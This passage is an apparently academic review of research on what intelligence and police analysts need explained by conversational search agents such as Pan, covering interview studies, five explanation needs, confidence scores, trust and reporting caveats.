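The analysts in these cases had searched the databases themselves or worked with people who had, so they had no reason to wonder how an agent had interpreted "linked" or whether it had stopped after three links. Their accounts are good evidence of what analysts look for, but contain little about which parts of an agent's answer analysts would want explained.

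One analyst did comment on algorithms directly, recalling a principal analyst who said that none of their staff would stand up in court if their evidence began with an algorithm. The analyst added that "an analyst always has to justify what they have done, so does a system". This analyst clearly demanded a traceable process but didn't specify what the trace should contain, and this is only one person's view.

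If all 658 questions had come directly from four one-hour interviews, the analysts would have produced nearly three a minute. In 2020 Hepenstal and colleagues described a set of over 500 questions as "akin to" those in the interviews, which suggests that the researchers wrote many of them as variations. The set probably grew between the 2020 and 2021 papers. The researchers also reported the analysts' experience differently, as at least five years in 2020 and more than three years in 2021. Both could be true, and the difference hardly affects the findings.

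The small sample is more of a problem, because four people's most memorable cases are unlikely to include everything analysts ask. Pan's ten intentions cover network analysis, in which analysts trace connections between people, phones, vehicles and places, and the published examples fit this well. But a fraud investigator or a military analyst might soon need functions Pan does not have.

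## Scenario-based interviews about an agent's answers

After interviewing analysts about their questions, Hepenstal and colleagues wrote some answers and showed them to four other analysts to learn what they need to know about an agent's answers. The team reported the results briefly in 2020 and at greater length in 2021. These later interviews are the closest the team's work comes to asking analysts directly what an agent should explain.

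### A scripted investigation with two versions of each answer

The four analysts had each spent more than ten years in an operational role and came from a different organisation than the earlier interviewees. Each interview lasted about an hour and followed a scripted investigation in which an analyst asks an agent questions. The researchers invented the data and wrote the agent's answers by hand, imitating what a real system could produce.

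The researchers wrote the agent's answers in two versions. One gave only the data behind the answer, and the other also described the search. In the published example, the question is whether any suspects are connected to a man called James White.

| Part of the answer | Data only | Data and process |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Yes, Frank Howes and Paul Keen | The same |
| Evidence | White was the victim of an assault, and Howes and Keen were suspects in it | The same |
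| Score | "Concept match confidence = 0.92" | The same |
| Search | No description | The agent looks for a path between White and suspects. It considers only single shortest paths and ignores more complex connections |

The analyst can learn a fair amount even from the data-only version, since it includes the event that connects the three men. But it gives no date or source for the assault, and doesn't show which James White the agent found. The word "suspects" is also ambiguous. Howes and Keen were suspects in the assault, but the analyst may have been asking about suspects in the current case.

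The analyst can tell from the description of the search that White and Howes could have other connections, such as a shared address, that the agent did not report. The description does not mention any limit on the number of links. The agent also found a link in the published example, so the example can't show how these analysts would have reacted to "No link found".

Two analysts saw the data-only version first, and two saw the fuller version first, in case the order affected what they noticed. Hepenstal and colleagues used the two versions to prompt the analysts to think about what else they would need, not to measure which version worked better.

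The interviewer asked analysts eight questions. Analysts said what they might need to understand about an individual output and about the whole system, and which mattered more. They then picked out the most and least helpful parts of the explanations and said what was missing. They compared the two versions and said which they preferred, if either. Finally, they said what they would ask an agent of their own and what they would want it to do.

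Neither paper reports how many analysts preferred each version, or whether they cared more about individual outputs or the whole system. These results would have been useful even from only four people, because the team's argument for describing processes depends on analysts wanting more than the evidence, and the interviewer had asked them about that.

### From 114 statements to five needs

A researcher took extensive notes, from which the team extracted 114 statements, 24 to 34 per analyst. One researcher then sorted the statements using Emergent Themes Analysis (ETA), in which a coder groups similar ideas into broad themes, then looks for narrower themes within each. ETA is quick and gives a structured impression of what people talked about. William Wong, a co-author of the Pan papers, had earlier tried out the method with Ann Blandford in a study of ambulance dispatchers.

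One analyst said, "I am concerned that info is missing because of search criteria." The coder placed this under the broad theme of system processes, then under the narrower theme of clarifying the system's inputs, and finally under a general need for clarification. Another statement was a question about how the agent had worked out its results and which methods it had applied. The coder also placed this under system processes and the need for clarification, but its narrower theme was clarifying the system's processes.

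The broad themes matched the parts of an agent: how it interprets the question, the data it holds, the entities it extracts, its response and its processes. Hepenstal and colleagues concluded that analysts have specific concerns about each part, so developers should not explain every part in the same way. However, this is also how a developer would divide an agent, and an analyst who worries about missing information may not care whether the search or the database is at fault. The division still helps developers see which part of the system they need to explain better.

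The coder grouped the narrower themes into five needs. Clarification is about meaning, such as what a term in the reply refers to, what a score measures or how the database is organised. For verification, the analyst wants to check that the agent has found the right person and understood the question, that its processes suit the task, and that the data are reliable. Justification covers the reasons for an answer and for the way the agent reached it. Exploration means looking beyond the answer at related records, source documents or further detail about the search. Continuation means getting help with the next step of the investigation, for example by drawing on earlier questions and answers.

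These needs overlap. An analyst who asks for James White's date of birth wants more detail about an entity (clarification) in order to check that he is the right man (verification). The researchers combined the two when they counted analysts' needs about entities.

### Which parts of the agent needed explaining

Hepenstal and colleagues listed a need only if at least two analysts expressed it about the same part of the agent. The table shows how many analysts expressed each need, and a dash means one or none.

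| Part of the agent | Clarification | Continuation | Exploration | Justification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the question | 3 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Data | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| Entities | 3, combined with verification | – | – | – | 3, combined with clarification |
| Response | 4 | – | 2 | 4 | – |
| Processes | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Processes were the only part to which all five needs applied. All four analysts wanted to check that the agent's processes were correct and to use that knowledge to decide what to do next. All four also wanted the response to be clear and to come with the data that justified it.

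According to the text of both papers, all the analysts identified clarification, verification and justification of processes as crucially important, but the table lists three analysts for clarification, four for verification and two for justification. The researchers may have meant that every analyst expressed at least one of these needs. The table is the safer guide, and it supports the claim that all the analysts wanted to verify processes, but not that they all wanted processes justified.

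With only four people, small differences between the numbers mean very little. If half of all analysts had a particular need, four chosen at random would all have it about one time in sixteen. A need shared by 40% of analysts would miss the two-analyst threshold nearly half the time, so a dash is not evidence that analysts don't need that explanation. Verifying the data has a dash, for example, although police routinely grade the reliability of their intelligence.

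### Knowing the data and the person

Three analysts wanted to know more about the data, including their source, how current they were and how the database was structured. Analyst 1 asked about "the information source and how complete is the database?" The answer about James White covered none of this. A twelve-year-old assault might matter little to a current case, and an out-of-date database might not show that the police had since cleared Keen.

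Knowing how the database is structured helps an analyst phrase questions. If it records who owns each phone but not who uses it, asking who used a phone will get a poor answer or none. The analyst would do better to ask who owns the phone, then find out separately whether somebody else had it that day.

Completeness is harder to explain than source or currency. An agent can list the databases it searched and when each was last updated, but it can't count the assaults that nobody reported. It can still state known gaps, such as having no phone records from before March.

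Analysts also wanted to be sure that the agent's answer was about the right person. Analyst 1 asked for more detail about entities to "confirm the person is of interest", and Analyst 3 saw room for interpretation in both the entities and the relations between them. With a name as common as James White, the agent could pick the wrong person, and its answer would be about somebody else even if the evidence and the description of the search were accurate. This is one of the easiest mistakes to prevent, since a date of birth or home address will often identify the right person.

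### Methods, omissions and evidence for court

All four analysts said several times that they wanted to know the agent's methods. Analysts 2, 3 and 4 also wanted to know its constraints, such as which questions it could not answer and what information a process had left out. These statements are the interviews' main support for the Algorithmic Transparency Framework, which holds that explaining the data is not enough.

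All three statements about constraints that Hepenstal and colleagues cite came from discussions of the data-and-process version. That version had just told the analysts that the agent ignored more complex connections, which may have led them to ask about other constraints. If so, analysts would raise the subject less often unprompted than they did in the interviews, and may not think to ask about a search's limits until an agent mentions one. That would strengthen the case for having agents mention them.

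Analyst 1 said that understanding the processes would "prompt adjustments to query" and increase confidence in the response. Confidence should increase only when the search was good.

The analysts wanted to know how to phrase their questions, to see what other analysts had asked before, and to verify that the agent had matched a question to the right intention. None was concerned about how the machine-learning model classified a question, and they could check the match without knowing how the classifier worked. However, the agent in the published example appears to have interpreted the question correctly. If the script had included some obvious misreadings, the analysts might have wanted to know why they happened.

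Court came up again in these interviews. Analyst 2 wanted "reproducible steps" that could serve as a justification there, and Analyst 1 wanted to be able to justify both the system's underlying rationale and any follow-up questions. To reproduce the answer about James White a year later, somebody would need the exact question, the contents of the database at the time, and the intention and functions behind the answer. A note that the agent looks for shortest paths covers only a small part of this.

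The investigation needs to record the analyst's reasons for asking follow-up questions as well as the agent's searches. A barrister might ask why the analyst went on to investigate Keen but not Howes. The agent's explanation of its first answer can't show why, because the analyst made that choice.

Analyst 4 raised "trust in the development pipeline", meaning the work that produced the process behind a result. An analyst can learn little about this from an agent's answers, and would need to know who built and tested the agent, on what data, and what changed in the latest version. Hepenstal and colleagues argue that developers must keep explaining the agent even after an analyst trusts it, because the analyst must be able to keep checking how each part works.

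### What the 0.92 measured

Both versions of the James White answer included the line "Concept match confidence = 0.92". "Concept" was the researchers' term for an intention, so the score, a made-up example, was meant to show the agent's confidence that it had matched the question to the right intention. It did not measure whether White was connected to Howes and Keen, but Analyst 3 took it to be about "the data itself, not the classification".

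This is an easy mistake to make because the score came right after the sentence about the assault and, as Hepenstal and colleagues point out, "confidence" and "accuracy" in intelligence work usually refer to the reliability of the information.

Suppose the agent's scores are well calibrated, so it picks the right intention for 92% of questions with a score of 0.92. Suppose the record of the assault came from an anonymous tip, and 60% of such tips are true. If the two are independent, the chance that the agent ran the right search and found a true report is 0.92 × 0.6, or about 55%. An analyst who took the 0.92 to cover the whole answer would be far too confident. An analyst could also be too doubtful, because an oddly worded question might score 0.5 even though the agent interpreted it correctly and found the link in a court record.

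It is unclear how many analysts made this mistake. In their results, Hepenstal and colleagues attribute the confusion to "analysts" but cite only Analyst 3. Later, when explaining why Pan shows no score, they write that all the analysts interviewed had described the score as misleading and confusing. Their table mentions a confusing metric under interpreting the question, where three analysts wanted clarification. The evidence is clear for Analyst 3, and the other three may well have agreed, but the paper does not quote them.

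More recent interviews suggest other people have this problem too, not just analysts. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, mock-ups of a conversation about the side effects of a medicine, some with confidence ratings of 85% or 30%. Some users read a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, and several switched between interpretations during a single interview.

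Yet all eight analysts agreed that knowing how confident a chatbot was mattered. One said it would help decide how much independent research to do. The analysts may likewise have been objecting to an unexplained number, not to hearing about the agent's uncertainty.

Developers could therefore give analysts the useful information in the score without showing the number. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to work out what a confidence value means before deciding how to present it, and to explain it in terms people already understand. It also suggests conveying confidence through the order of results or a recommended action. When the match score is low, an agent could ask, "Did you mean suspects in this investigation, or suspects in any recorded crime?" The analyst can answer that question, but could infer from a score of 0.55 only that something might be wrong.

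Leaving out the score altogether is a problem when two intentions fit a question almost equally well, because the agent may pick the wrong one and present its answer like any other. Analysts need to know that the agent nearly chose a different search, even if they don't need the exact score.

### Answers that don't try to sound human

Hepenstal and colleagues concluded that analysts did not want an agent's responses to seem human. Analyst 2 wanted a "clear, logical, impersonal response", and another interview statement was that the agent should make clear whether the analyst was dealing with a human or a machine. All four analysts wanted the response clarified, but that category covered terminology as well as attempts to sound human, so the number who objected to humanness is unknown.

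The wording of the script may have contributed. Analyst 2 asked for an impersonal response when discussing the data-and-process version, in which the agent described its search in the first person ("I am looking for a connecting path"). The researchers don't comment on this. Objecting to the first person would be sensible, because an analyst can't put a piece of software's "I" into a statement for court.

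This preference conflicts with much research on chatbots. Hepenstal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Abigail See and others that used "humanness" and "engagingness" to measure the overall quality of a conversation. For intelligence work, Hepenstal and colleagues suggest judging agents by how well they help analysts understand answers and avoid bias.

A human manner can also mislead people about what an agent can do. People asked IKEA's Anna more silly questions because its makers had tried to make it seem human. Hepenstal and colleagues also cite a study in which people lying about an image behaved more strategically when the agent conversed more skilfully. They do not know whether analysts would also change their behaviour, but they worry that a persuasive agent could steer an investigation in a direction the evidence doesn't support. The effect might be small in any one answer but build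 up over many.

### How Pan put the needs into practice

Hepenstal and colleagues built Pan to study these needs further than a handwritten script allowed, and they trace several of its features to specific interview statements. Their main example is the question "Who is linked to IDMOB3?", where IDMOB3 is a phone.

Pan shows identifiers beside names because analysts wanted to check that it had found the right entity. For Susan Leech, it shows "IDSusanLeech". This mostly repeats the name, which is enough in a fictional database with one Susan Leech. In a police database with several, the analyst would need something that tells them apart.

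Pan's replies are short and impersonal, and repeat the entities from the question. They follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a person makes a claim and supports it. For example, Pan gives the claim that Susan Leech is linked to the phone IDMOB3, then describes the evidence, which Hepenstal and colleagues call the "warrant". Toulmin, however, called the evidence "data" and used "warrant" for the rule that connects the data to the claim. Here, the rule is that anyone who took part directly in a recorded activity with the phone counts as linked to it. An analyst could accept all the evidence and still disagree with that rule, but has to open a separate panel to find it because Pan's reply leaves it out.

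Analysts can also see the evidence as a graph. If they hover over an eye icon beside an answer, Pan fades everything except the records behind that answer. Double-clicking an entity opens its details, and analysts can add neighbouring records that were not part of the answer. They can also build one graph from several questions, which helps them continue an inquiry. Analyst 3 had asked for short answers with the "ability to drill down further into data". Hepenstal and colleagues hoped that exploring the records around an answer would also help analysts notice things an automated search might cause them to miss.

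Another layout emphasises the structure of the data, to help analysts phrase their questions. The researchers showed this structure in full, including the technical points that record who took part in each event. They knew they could simplify it, but first wanted to see how analysts coped with all of it. In either layout, the graph contains only records that the agent has retrieved, so Analyst 1 cannot tell from it how complete the database is.

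Clicking a lightbulb icon opens the panel that explains Pan's processes. The panel lists the cues Pan took from the question and describes the search's goals, actions and constraints. For IDMOB3, the action is "retrieve direct information", so an analyst who wanted wider connections can see that Pan ran the wrong search.

The panel also leads to Pan's suggested alternatives, each with example questions that would trigger it. This was a response to Analyst 1, who had asked, "what is the right language and way to ask the question?" The examples also partly let analysts see what others have asked, although the first ones came from the researchers' training questions.

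Pan doesn't show match scores, but it uses them to help choose which alternatives to suggest. An analyst sees these alternatives only after deciding to look for them. Pan would be safer if it showed them automatically whenever two intentions had nearly equal scores.

Some of the analysts' requests have no clear equivalent on these screens. The panel describes the search behind one answer, but it lacks the full record of questions, searches and database contents needed to reproduce an investigation for court. It also doesn't show how the developers tested Pan, which Analyst 4 asked about. Both would be worth adding to an agent for real casework, and neither depends on Pan's particular way of interpreting questions.

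### How much four interviews can establish

The strongest results are that all four experienced analysts independently wanted to see the data behind an answer and to check the process that produced it. These requests are modest and fit analysts' existing duties, so few of their colleagues would probably disagree. It is less certain that the five needs are the right categories or that the list is complete.

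To keep the coding consistent, Hepenstal and colleagues had one person code all the statements, which probably helped. But a second coder could have shown whether someone else would sort them the same way, which is uncertain because clarification and verification are so similar. The team had also argued in 2019 that analysts need to see a system's goals and constraints. A coder who shared that view might have been quick to notice statements that agreed with it.

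Hepenstal and colleagues extracted the statements from a researcher's notes, and some of the published ones read like notes, so their exact wording should not carry much weight. The published quotations are also unevenly spread across the analysts. In the 2021 paper, seven of the 13 quotations attributed to a particular analyst come from Analyst 1, and only one each from Analysts 2 and 4. The counts in the table suggest that the others shared many of Analyst 1's concerns, but the paper presents those concerns mostly in Analyst 1's words.

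All four analysts had long experience, and they knew what a court would ask and where police data tend to be weak. A new analyst might accept a fluent answer more readily, or might need help with terms that these four took for granted. Hepenstal and colleagues suggest that the five needs also apply to other tools, such as facial recognition, where an analyst should know which features the model relies on and whether the suspect's photograph is good enough. That is plausible, but these analysts did not assess such a tool.

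The biggest limitation is that the analysts didn't use a working agent. Hepenstal and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to assess a system in detail without trying it in a realistic situation. The analysts followed someone else's line of inquiry, so they had less reason to question the answers than if they were responsible for the conclusion. They could only speculate about what would worry them in a real case. They also judged their own understanding, and an analyst can find an explanation clear but still be wrong about what the agent searched.

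## Interviews and surveys in other intelligence settings

The scenario-based interviews identified five needs: clarification, verification, justification, exploration and continuation. Naval, defence and national security staff have described several of the same needs, though their interviewers asked different questions about different tools. They also said that analysts learn a great deal about a tool from other people, which the five needs mostly leave out. These people include the colleagues who use the tool, the staff who prepare its data and the experts who vouch for it.

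### Why people gained or lost trust

For *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) interviewed American intelligence professionals and collected 30 real incidents that had made them trust an AI system more or less. Explainability and the system's performance were the most prominent factors, and most incidents involved more than one factor.

*Trustable AI*, an earlier paper by Dorton and Harper, describes nine incidents from naval intelligence, four in which people gained trust and five in which they lost it. It also describes an event on an aircraft carrier off Virginia, where the software labelled each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. A junior sailor on watch, who didn't know this, reported an aerial threat to the ship's Tactical Action Officer. The officer nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising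 that the threat could not be there.

The label was correct under the software's rule. A sailor who knew the rule would have understood that the software had only failed to exclude the threat. With Pan, the main worry was negative answers, but here a positive answer misled somebody because nothing in the system explained its rule. The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and the whole section, who needed nearly half the deployment to win it back. An analyst who passes on a misread answer can expect a similar loss of trust.

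Explainability featured in eight of the nine naval incidents, including all five in which users lost trust. Search and rescue planners could not verify a mapping product or find its errors because they didn't understand the theory behind it. A signals collector did better with an imperfect system because they knew its strengths and weaknesses. They used it to pick out signals worth a closer look, but did not depend on it to classify them.

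The count of eight cannot show whether clarification, verification or justification mattered most. Dorton and Harper treated understandability, explainability and feedback as a single factor covering what a system was doing, why and how, which overlaps with all three. Participants also chose the events themselves, which favours dramatic ones, and a gain in trust does not show that the system deserved it.

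Usefulness was the next most common factor, appearing in six incidents. One analyst said that being unable to use a particular tool would be "a mission failure". An analyst who depends on a tool that heavily will probably keep using it even if it explains very little.

### What analysts learn from other people

In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) reexamined the 30 incidents, looking beyond the pair of user and machine (hence "supradyadic"). He found 27 cases in which a participant's trust depended on how other people dealt with the system.

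| What affected trust | Cases |
|---|---|
| Whether users or subject experts helped to develop the system | 10 |
| How well other people labelled or entered its data | 7 |
| Whether people who weren't using the AI confirmed its output | 4 |
| Whether colleagues still knew enough to spot its errors | 2 |
| How colleagues used its output | 2 |
| Whether technical help was at hand | 1 |
| Whether users could send feedback to the developers | 1 |

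One participant complained that the analysts who labelled training data could not answer "I don't know" and had to choose a label. Police records can have the same weakness. If a form requires an officer to name a phone's owner, the officer may guess, and the guess becomes a link in the knowledge graph. The agent can then show the analyst a genuine record of the link, but not how sure the officer was.

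Dorton doubts that all 27 cases belong together, because learning that a system has bad data may just be an ordinary reason to expect it to perform poorly. The distinction matters little for analysts, since an explanation of a single answer would not tell them about the data labelling either way. In the published quotations from the scenario-based interviews, only Analyst 4 raised "trust in the development pipeline", but the American incidents suggest that this concern is fairly common.

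Colleagues' recommendations also affected trust. In two of the four naval incidents where people gained trust, someone had endorsed the tool, and one participant trusted it slightly before using it because the team already did. Trusting a tool because colleagues do is a sensible way to start, but they may never have checked what it misses. A recommendation is therefore more helpful if it comes from a colleague who can describe the tool's failures than from one who just likes it.

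British defence analysts also rely on their peers. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with experienced analysts from UK Defence Intelligence, whose specialisms included cyber threats, maritime activity and terrorist groups. The researchers interviewed seven analysts but used only six of the interviews, because the seventh analyst had a very different role. Each analyst described a memorable piece of analysis, as in the interviews behind Pan, and could then check a diagram of their account. They did not assess an agent.

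Four of the six analysts described colleagues challenging their hypotheses, for instance by making them defend an argument. Four also said they recorded their judgements and caveats, with an audit trail back to the original reports. These habits closely resemble verification and justification, although the analysts applied them to their own work. Because nobody had prompted them with an agent's explanations, their accounts support the idea that both needs come from the job itself.

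Peer review is another reason to save the search limit and the list of databases with each answer, because a colleague needs both to properly challenge "No link found."

Intelligence analysts evaluated CISpaces, a tool that helps people identify credible interpretations of evidence. *Human machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* attributes the drawbacks they found to poor integration with their organisations' standard input and output formats, not to the underlying technology. A conversational agent may likewise explain its search well but still leave the analyst to retype everything into the case record.

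Hepenstal and colleagues also worry that software could keep analysts from learning what is normal in their field. Defence analysts learn this by reading a steady flow of reports. If software extracts the names and events into a database, they may stop reading the reports. They would save time at first, but later find it harder to spot unusual events or missing information. The researchers inferred this from the interviews and did not observe it. However, two of Dorton's participants had lost trust in AI because their colleagues had come to depend on it and could no longer recognise its errors.

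The same could happen with a conversational agent that answers a question without showing the surrounding reports. Hepenstal and colleagues suggest visual displays that let analysts keep building background knowledge. A new analyst would probably still need to read some reports in full.

Analysts learn much of what they know about each other's reports through conversation. Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*, interviewed American analysts with six months to 26 years of experience to help design a system that would write tailored daily reports. They planned to recruit eight to ten analysts. The analysts described finished reports that "die" in a database because interested colleagues never receive a notification. Some analysts phone those colleagues and talk them through the difficult parts.

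These findings are preliminary, and some may come from a single interview. They suggest that an agent could help with continuation by finding a report that an analyst had missed. They also suggest that if the agent then summarised the report, the analyst might not phone its author, and would miss any doubts the author had voiced but not written down.

### Different explanations for different jobs

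Hepenstal and McNeish (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the explanation people need depends on their role and on which part of the system they are asking about. A developer investigating why an agent misread a question needs the scores for each possible intention. An analyst needs to know which search the agent ran, and a barrister may need to know whether anyone could repeat it.

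The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, reached a similar view in its 2022 report *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, CETaS consulted people in the field and found that technical explanations of machine learning tended to concentrate on mathematics. UKAuthority reports that CETaS recommended tailoring explanations to the reader's expertise. CETaS also advised those introducing the technology to understand analysts' working environments first, because how analysts handle a system's output depends heavily on context.

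CETaS saw the most promise in using machine learning to sort and prioritise large amounts of data. This creates the same difficulty as a failed link search, because an analyst can read the documents a tool ranks highest but will probably never see the ones it ranks lowest. If the tool had skipped every document in Polish, an explanation of why the top document ranked highly would not reveal this, however well tailored it was.

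Readers could also choose the level of detail. The National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence staff, reports two studies in which people performed better and engaged more with their task when they could customise how much an AI agent explained. This is a good reason to make the detail adjustable, as long as the search limit is always visible.

### Which caveats to pass on

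Analysts often report to people who have never used the agent. The CETaS report *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines what such readers need to know. It also argues that analysts who refuse to use AI may fail in their professional duty. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the British government, commissioned the report with the intelligence agency GCHQ.

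The researchers spoke to 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups. They also ran an exercise on election security with 16 senior officials, who had to respond to results from an imaginary classification system.

Interview and focus group participants generally thought that most final reports need only a statement that AI was used, because the analyst should already have allowed for its error rates. One participant said that if a report requires any skill from the reader, "it has gone wrong".

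The officials in the exercise were harder to satisfy. They scrutinised the AI results far more than they normally would other intelligence, and wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret. They were more willing to believe that AI had identified an event than that it had worked out the cause. They would use its results to direct further inquiries, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

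Few of the officials asked for technical details such as how developers had trained the model. Whatever their expertise, they wanted assurance that it performed well and that they could depend on it. One official knew so little about AI that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. More statistics on the page would probably have made this worse.

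The British analysts wanted justification, meaning reasons they could check themselves, whereas the officials wanted assurance that somebody competent had already checked. That is reasonable for a minister with ten minutes to read a report, but it makes the analyst's own checks more important.

Hughes and colleagues say that whether to mention AI should depend on how much it influenced the judgement. If it only helped corroborate a source, mentioning it may distract readers or lead them to give the tool too much weight. If an error in its output could invalidate the whole assessment, readers should know. The researchers asked the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment to set the threshold in new guidance.

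A practical test for each caveat is whether it could change what the reader does. Suppose a police commander wants to know whether C is working with D, and an agent has found no link. The table shows how an analyst might divide the information.

| Information about the search | Commander | Technical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| It stopped at three links | Yes, in plain words | Yes |
| It had no phone records from before March | Yes | Yes |
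| A manual search of custody records also found nothing | Yes | If relevant to the review |
| The question matched an intention with a score of 0.92 | No | Yes |
| Developers tested the classifier on 132 questions | On request | Yes |

The analyst could tell the commander: "We found no recorded connection within three steps. They may have a more distant connection, and we had no phone records from before March." A commander can understand this without knowing anything about AI, and might decide to request the missing records. The statement "AI was used in this assessment" would not prompt that request, and might lead the commander to trust the result too little or too much.

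### Why one confidence rating is not enough

Hughes and colleagues propose a way to simplify technical information as it moves up to decision makers. The analyst would start with measures such as error rates and details of the training data, reduce them to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help the analyst choose a term from the probability yardstick and decide how to describe their own confidence.

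An accuracy figure can mislead unless somebody relates it to the case. Suppose 100 of 10,000 social media accounts are fake. A tool correctly flags 90 of them, but also flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine accounts, which is 495. It classifies nearly 95% of all accounts correctly, yet only 90 of the 585 it flags are fake, or about 15%. An official who hears "95% accurate" could easily assume that a flagged account is almost certainly fake.

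A search limit is even harder to fit into such a rating. Pan might correctly answer every question about whether two people are connected within three links. It would then score perfectly for accuracy and consistency but still miss C's four-link connection to D, so the analyst has to explain the limit in words.

### Who should carry the technical detail

Hughes and colleagues say the team that produces an assessment should be responsible for evaluating the technical measures and allowing for them in its conclusions. To help analysts do this, they recommend an accreditation programme to check that AI systems meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency. Each organisation would then test whether a system suited a particular problem. Senior readers could ask for technical annexes and have a short expert briefing before an important decision.

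This division of work is sensible because an analyst cannot test a whole model during a case, and an accreditor cannot know that a particular investigation depends on a four-link connection. The analyst has to work out what the general test results mean for the question at hand.

Doing so takes training, which was not among the five needs, perhaps because the interviewer asked about the agent rather than the analysts' own skills. Hughes and colleagues want analysts to learn how to question and evaluate AI results, and to practise with models in simulations. They also recommend a formal study of what training analysts need. Two years later, Ellison (2026) still argued for AI literacy training in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*.

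Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. That would be reasonable if officials had seen evidence that a system worked well, but people can also get used to a tool without learning how often it is wrong. Accreditation should not lapse just because officials have stopped asking about it.

The report by Hughes and colleagues deals with national strategy. It deliberately leaves out operational decisions and the use of AI results to justify investigations or warrant applications. A police commander may have less time than a minister, and a defendant may later challenge the evidence. The interviewees' view that most reports need only mention AI should not become a rule for police work without separate research.

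### Evidence on language models

British criminal justice agencies are already trying generative tools. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025) lists 58 AI tools, including some that write or summarise documents or retrieve information from knowledge bases. Interviews for the project showed strong and growing interest in LLMs.

Research on how analysts judge these tools is less advanced. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) considers systems built on foundation models, the broad class that includes LLMs. According to the paper, it was still unclear how analysts engage with such a system's statements of uncertainty, or how much those statements affect trust and reliance. The researchers proposed a study to find out.

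In the CETaS interviews, one government participant said that an LLM must cite its sources accurately so that analysts can verify the information. Participants also thought analysts would need to learn how to phrase their questions. Analyst 1 had similarly wanted to know the right language to use with a simpler agent.

The views of people in other occupations give some idea of what else analysts may want. *From keywords to semantics* (2025) reports how people who search for research datasets regard LLMs. Participants wanted to know where the model looks for data, what its limitations are, how confident it is and how it uses their query. These wishes are close to clarification and verification, even though the participants did not have to defend an arrest or a military assessment.

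The participants did not fully trust LLMs, partly because the responses were inconsistent. They double-checked results and tried several models and several wordings of the same query. An analyst could do the same, but agreement between answers may not be corroboration. If two models search the same database and both skip the phone records, the second answer of "No link found" adds little evidence to the first.

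By contrast, *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025) found that most of its participants, who use an LLM to analyse qualitative data, judged the system by whether its results were meaningful and of good quality, and did not examine its reasoning. Only those who knew about LLMs' limitations valued detailed rationales, and even they preferred to go straight to the data.

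This seems to contradict the British interviews, in which all four analysts wanted to verify the agent's processes. The material may explain part of the difference. Someone who has a set of texts can check a summary against them, but an analyst who is told "No link found" has nothing to check that against. The British script's description of the search may also have prompted the analysts to want verification. Analysts who know least about LLMs may be the least likely to look for the caveats, even though they may need them most.

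*Using ChatGPT to Support Criminal Investigations* (Alotaibi and Baber, 2024) cannot show what analysts need to know about ChatGPT, because its participants did not use ChatGPT or assess its explanations. They were eight PhD candidates with no experience of intelligence analysis, who worked in pairs to investigate a fictional case of drug trafficking and money laundering. The researchers separately asked ChatGPT for a series of investigative questions and compared these with the participants' questions.

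The comparison was also uneven because ChatGPT received only a summary of the evidence, while the participants had all of it. ChatGPT suggested looking for "unusual transactions", whereas the participants looked for sums above £10,000. A real analyst using an LLM would need to know whether it had applied a threshold like this, and who chose it. ChatGPT's answers also changed when the researchers listed the types of evidence in a different order, which an analyst would have no reason to expect.

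### What people report and what they do

Interviews can record what analysts say they want from a system, but not whether they would use it. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined both in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*. They studied LATIS, a tool that ranks crimes by how likely they are to involve the same offender. Analysts at the National Crime Agency use it to look for links between serious sexual offences. LATIS is neither conversational nor an LLM.

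In focus groups held before the tool was developed, analysts asked for transparency about its predictions and wanted to make the final decision themselves. The tool therefore shows how much each of five features, such as distance or similarity of behaviour, contributed to a crime's score. Analysts can also open a table of the offenders' recorded behaviours, which does not use the AI predictions.

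Six analysts then tested the tool in 16 sessions with real crime data. Woodhams and colleagues watched them, tracked their eye movements and mouse clicks, and gave them questionnaires. The analysts paid attention to the various features and often checked the predictions against the table of behaviours. They found the tool easy to use but had more mixed views on its usefulness.

The analysts checked the AI results while working, which is better evidence that they want to verify them than an interview would be. However, two researchers were in the room, which may have made the analysts more careful, and looking at a feature does not prove that they understood it. Every list of 20 crimes included at least one that was truly linked to the original offence, although the analysts did not know this. The study therefore cannot show whether they would have noticed a list with no real links.

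People may also be unaware of what influences them. In an experiment by the National Intelligence University, participants who did not consider themselves experts were significantly more likely to accept an AI agent's recommendations when the agent changed how it presented its recommendations each time. If an interviewer had asked these participants why, probably few would have mentioned the presentation.

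## Experiments with practising analysts

In interviews, analysts asked to see how an agent searches, but this doesn't show that seeing it helps them. To test whether it does, Hepenstal and colleagues had ten analysts investigate a fictional crime with Pan and let only five of them see the goals and constraints of its searches. The team's 2021 paper mainly reports what the analysts said, and a short 2023 paper adds five hypotheses and statistical tests. Both quote the same remarks at the same points in the recordings, so they describe one experiment and count as one piece of evidence.

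### The owner of a phone

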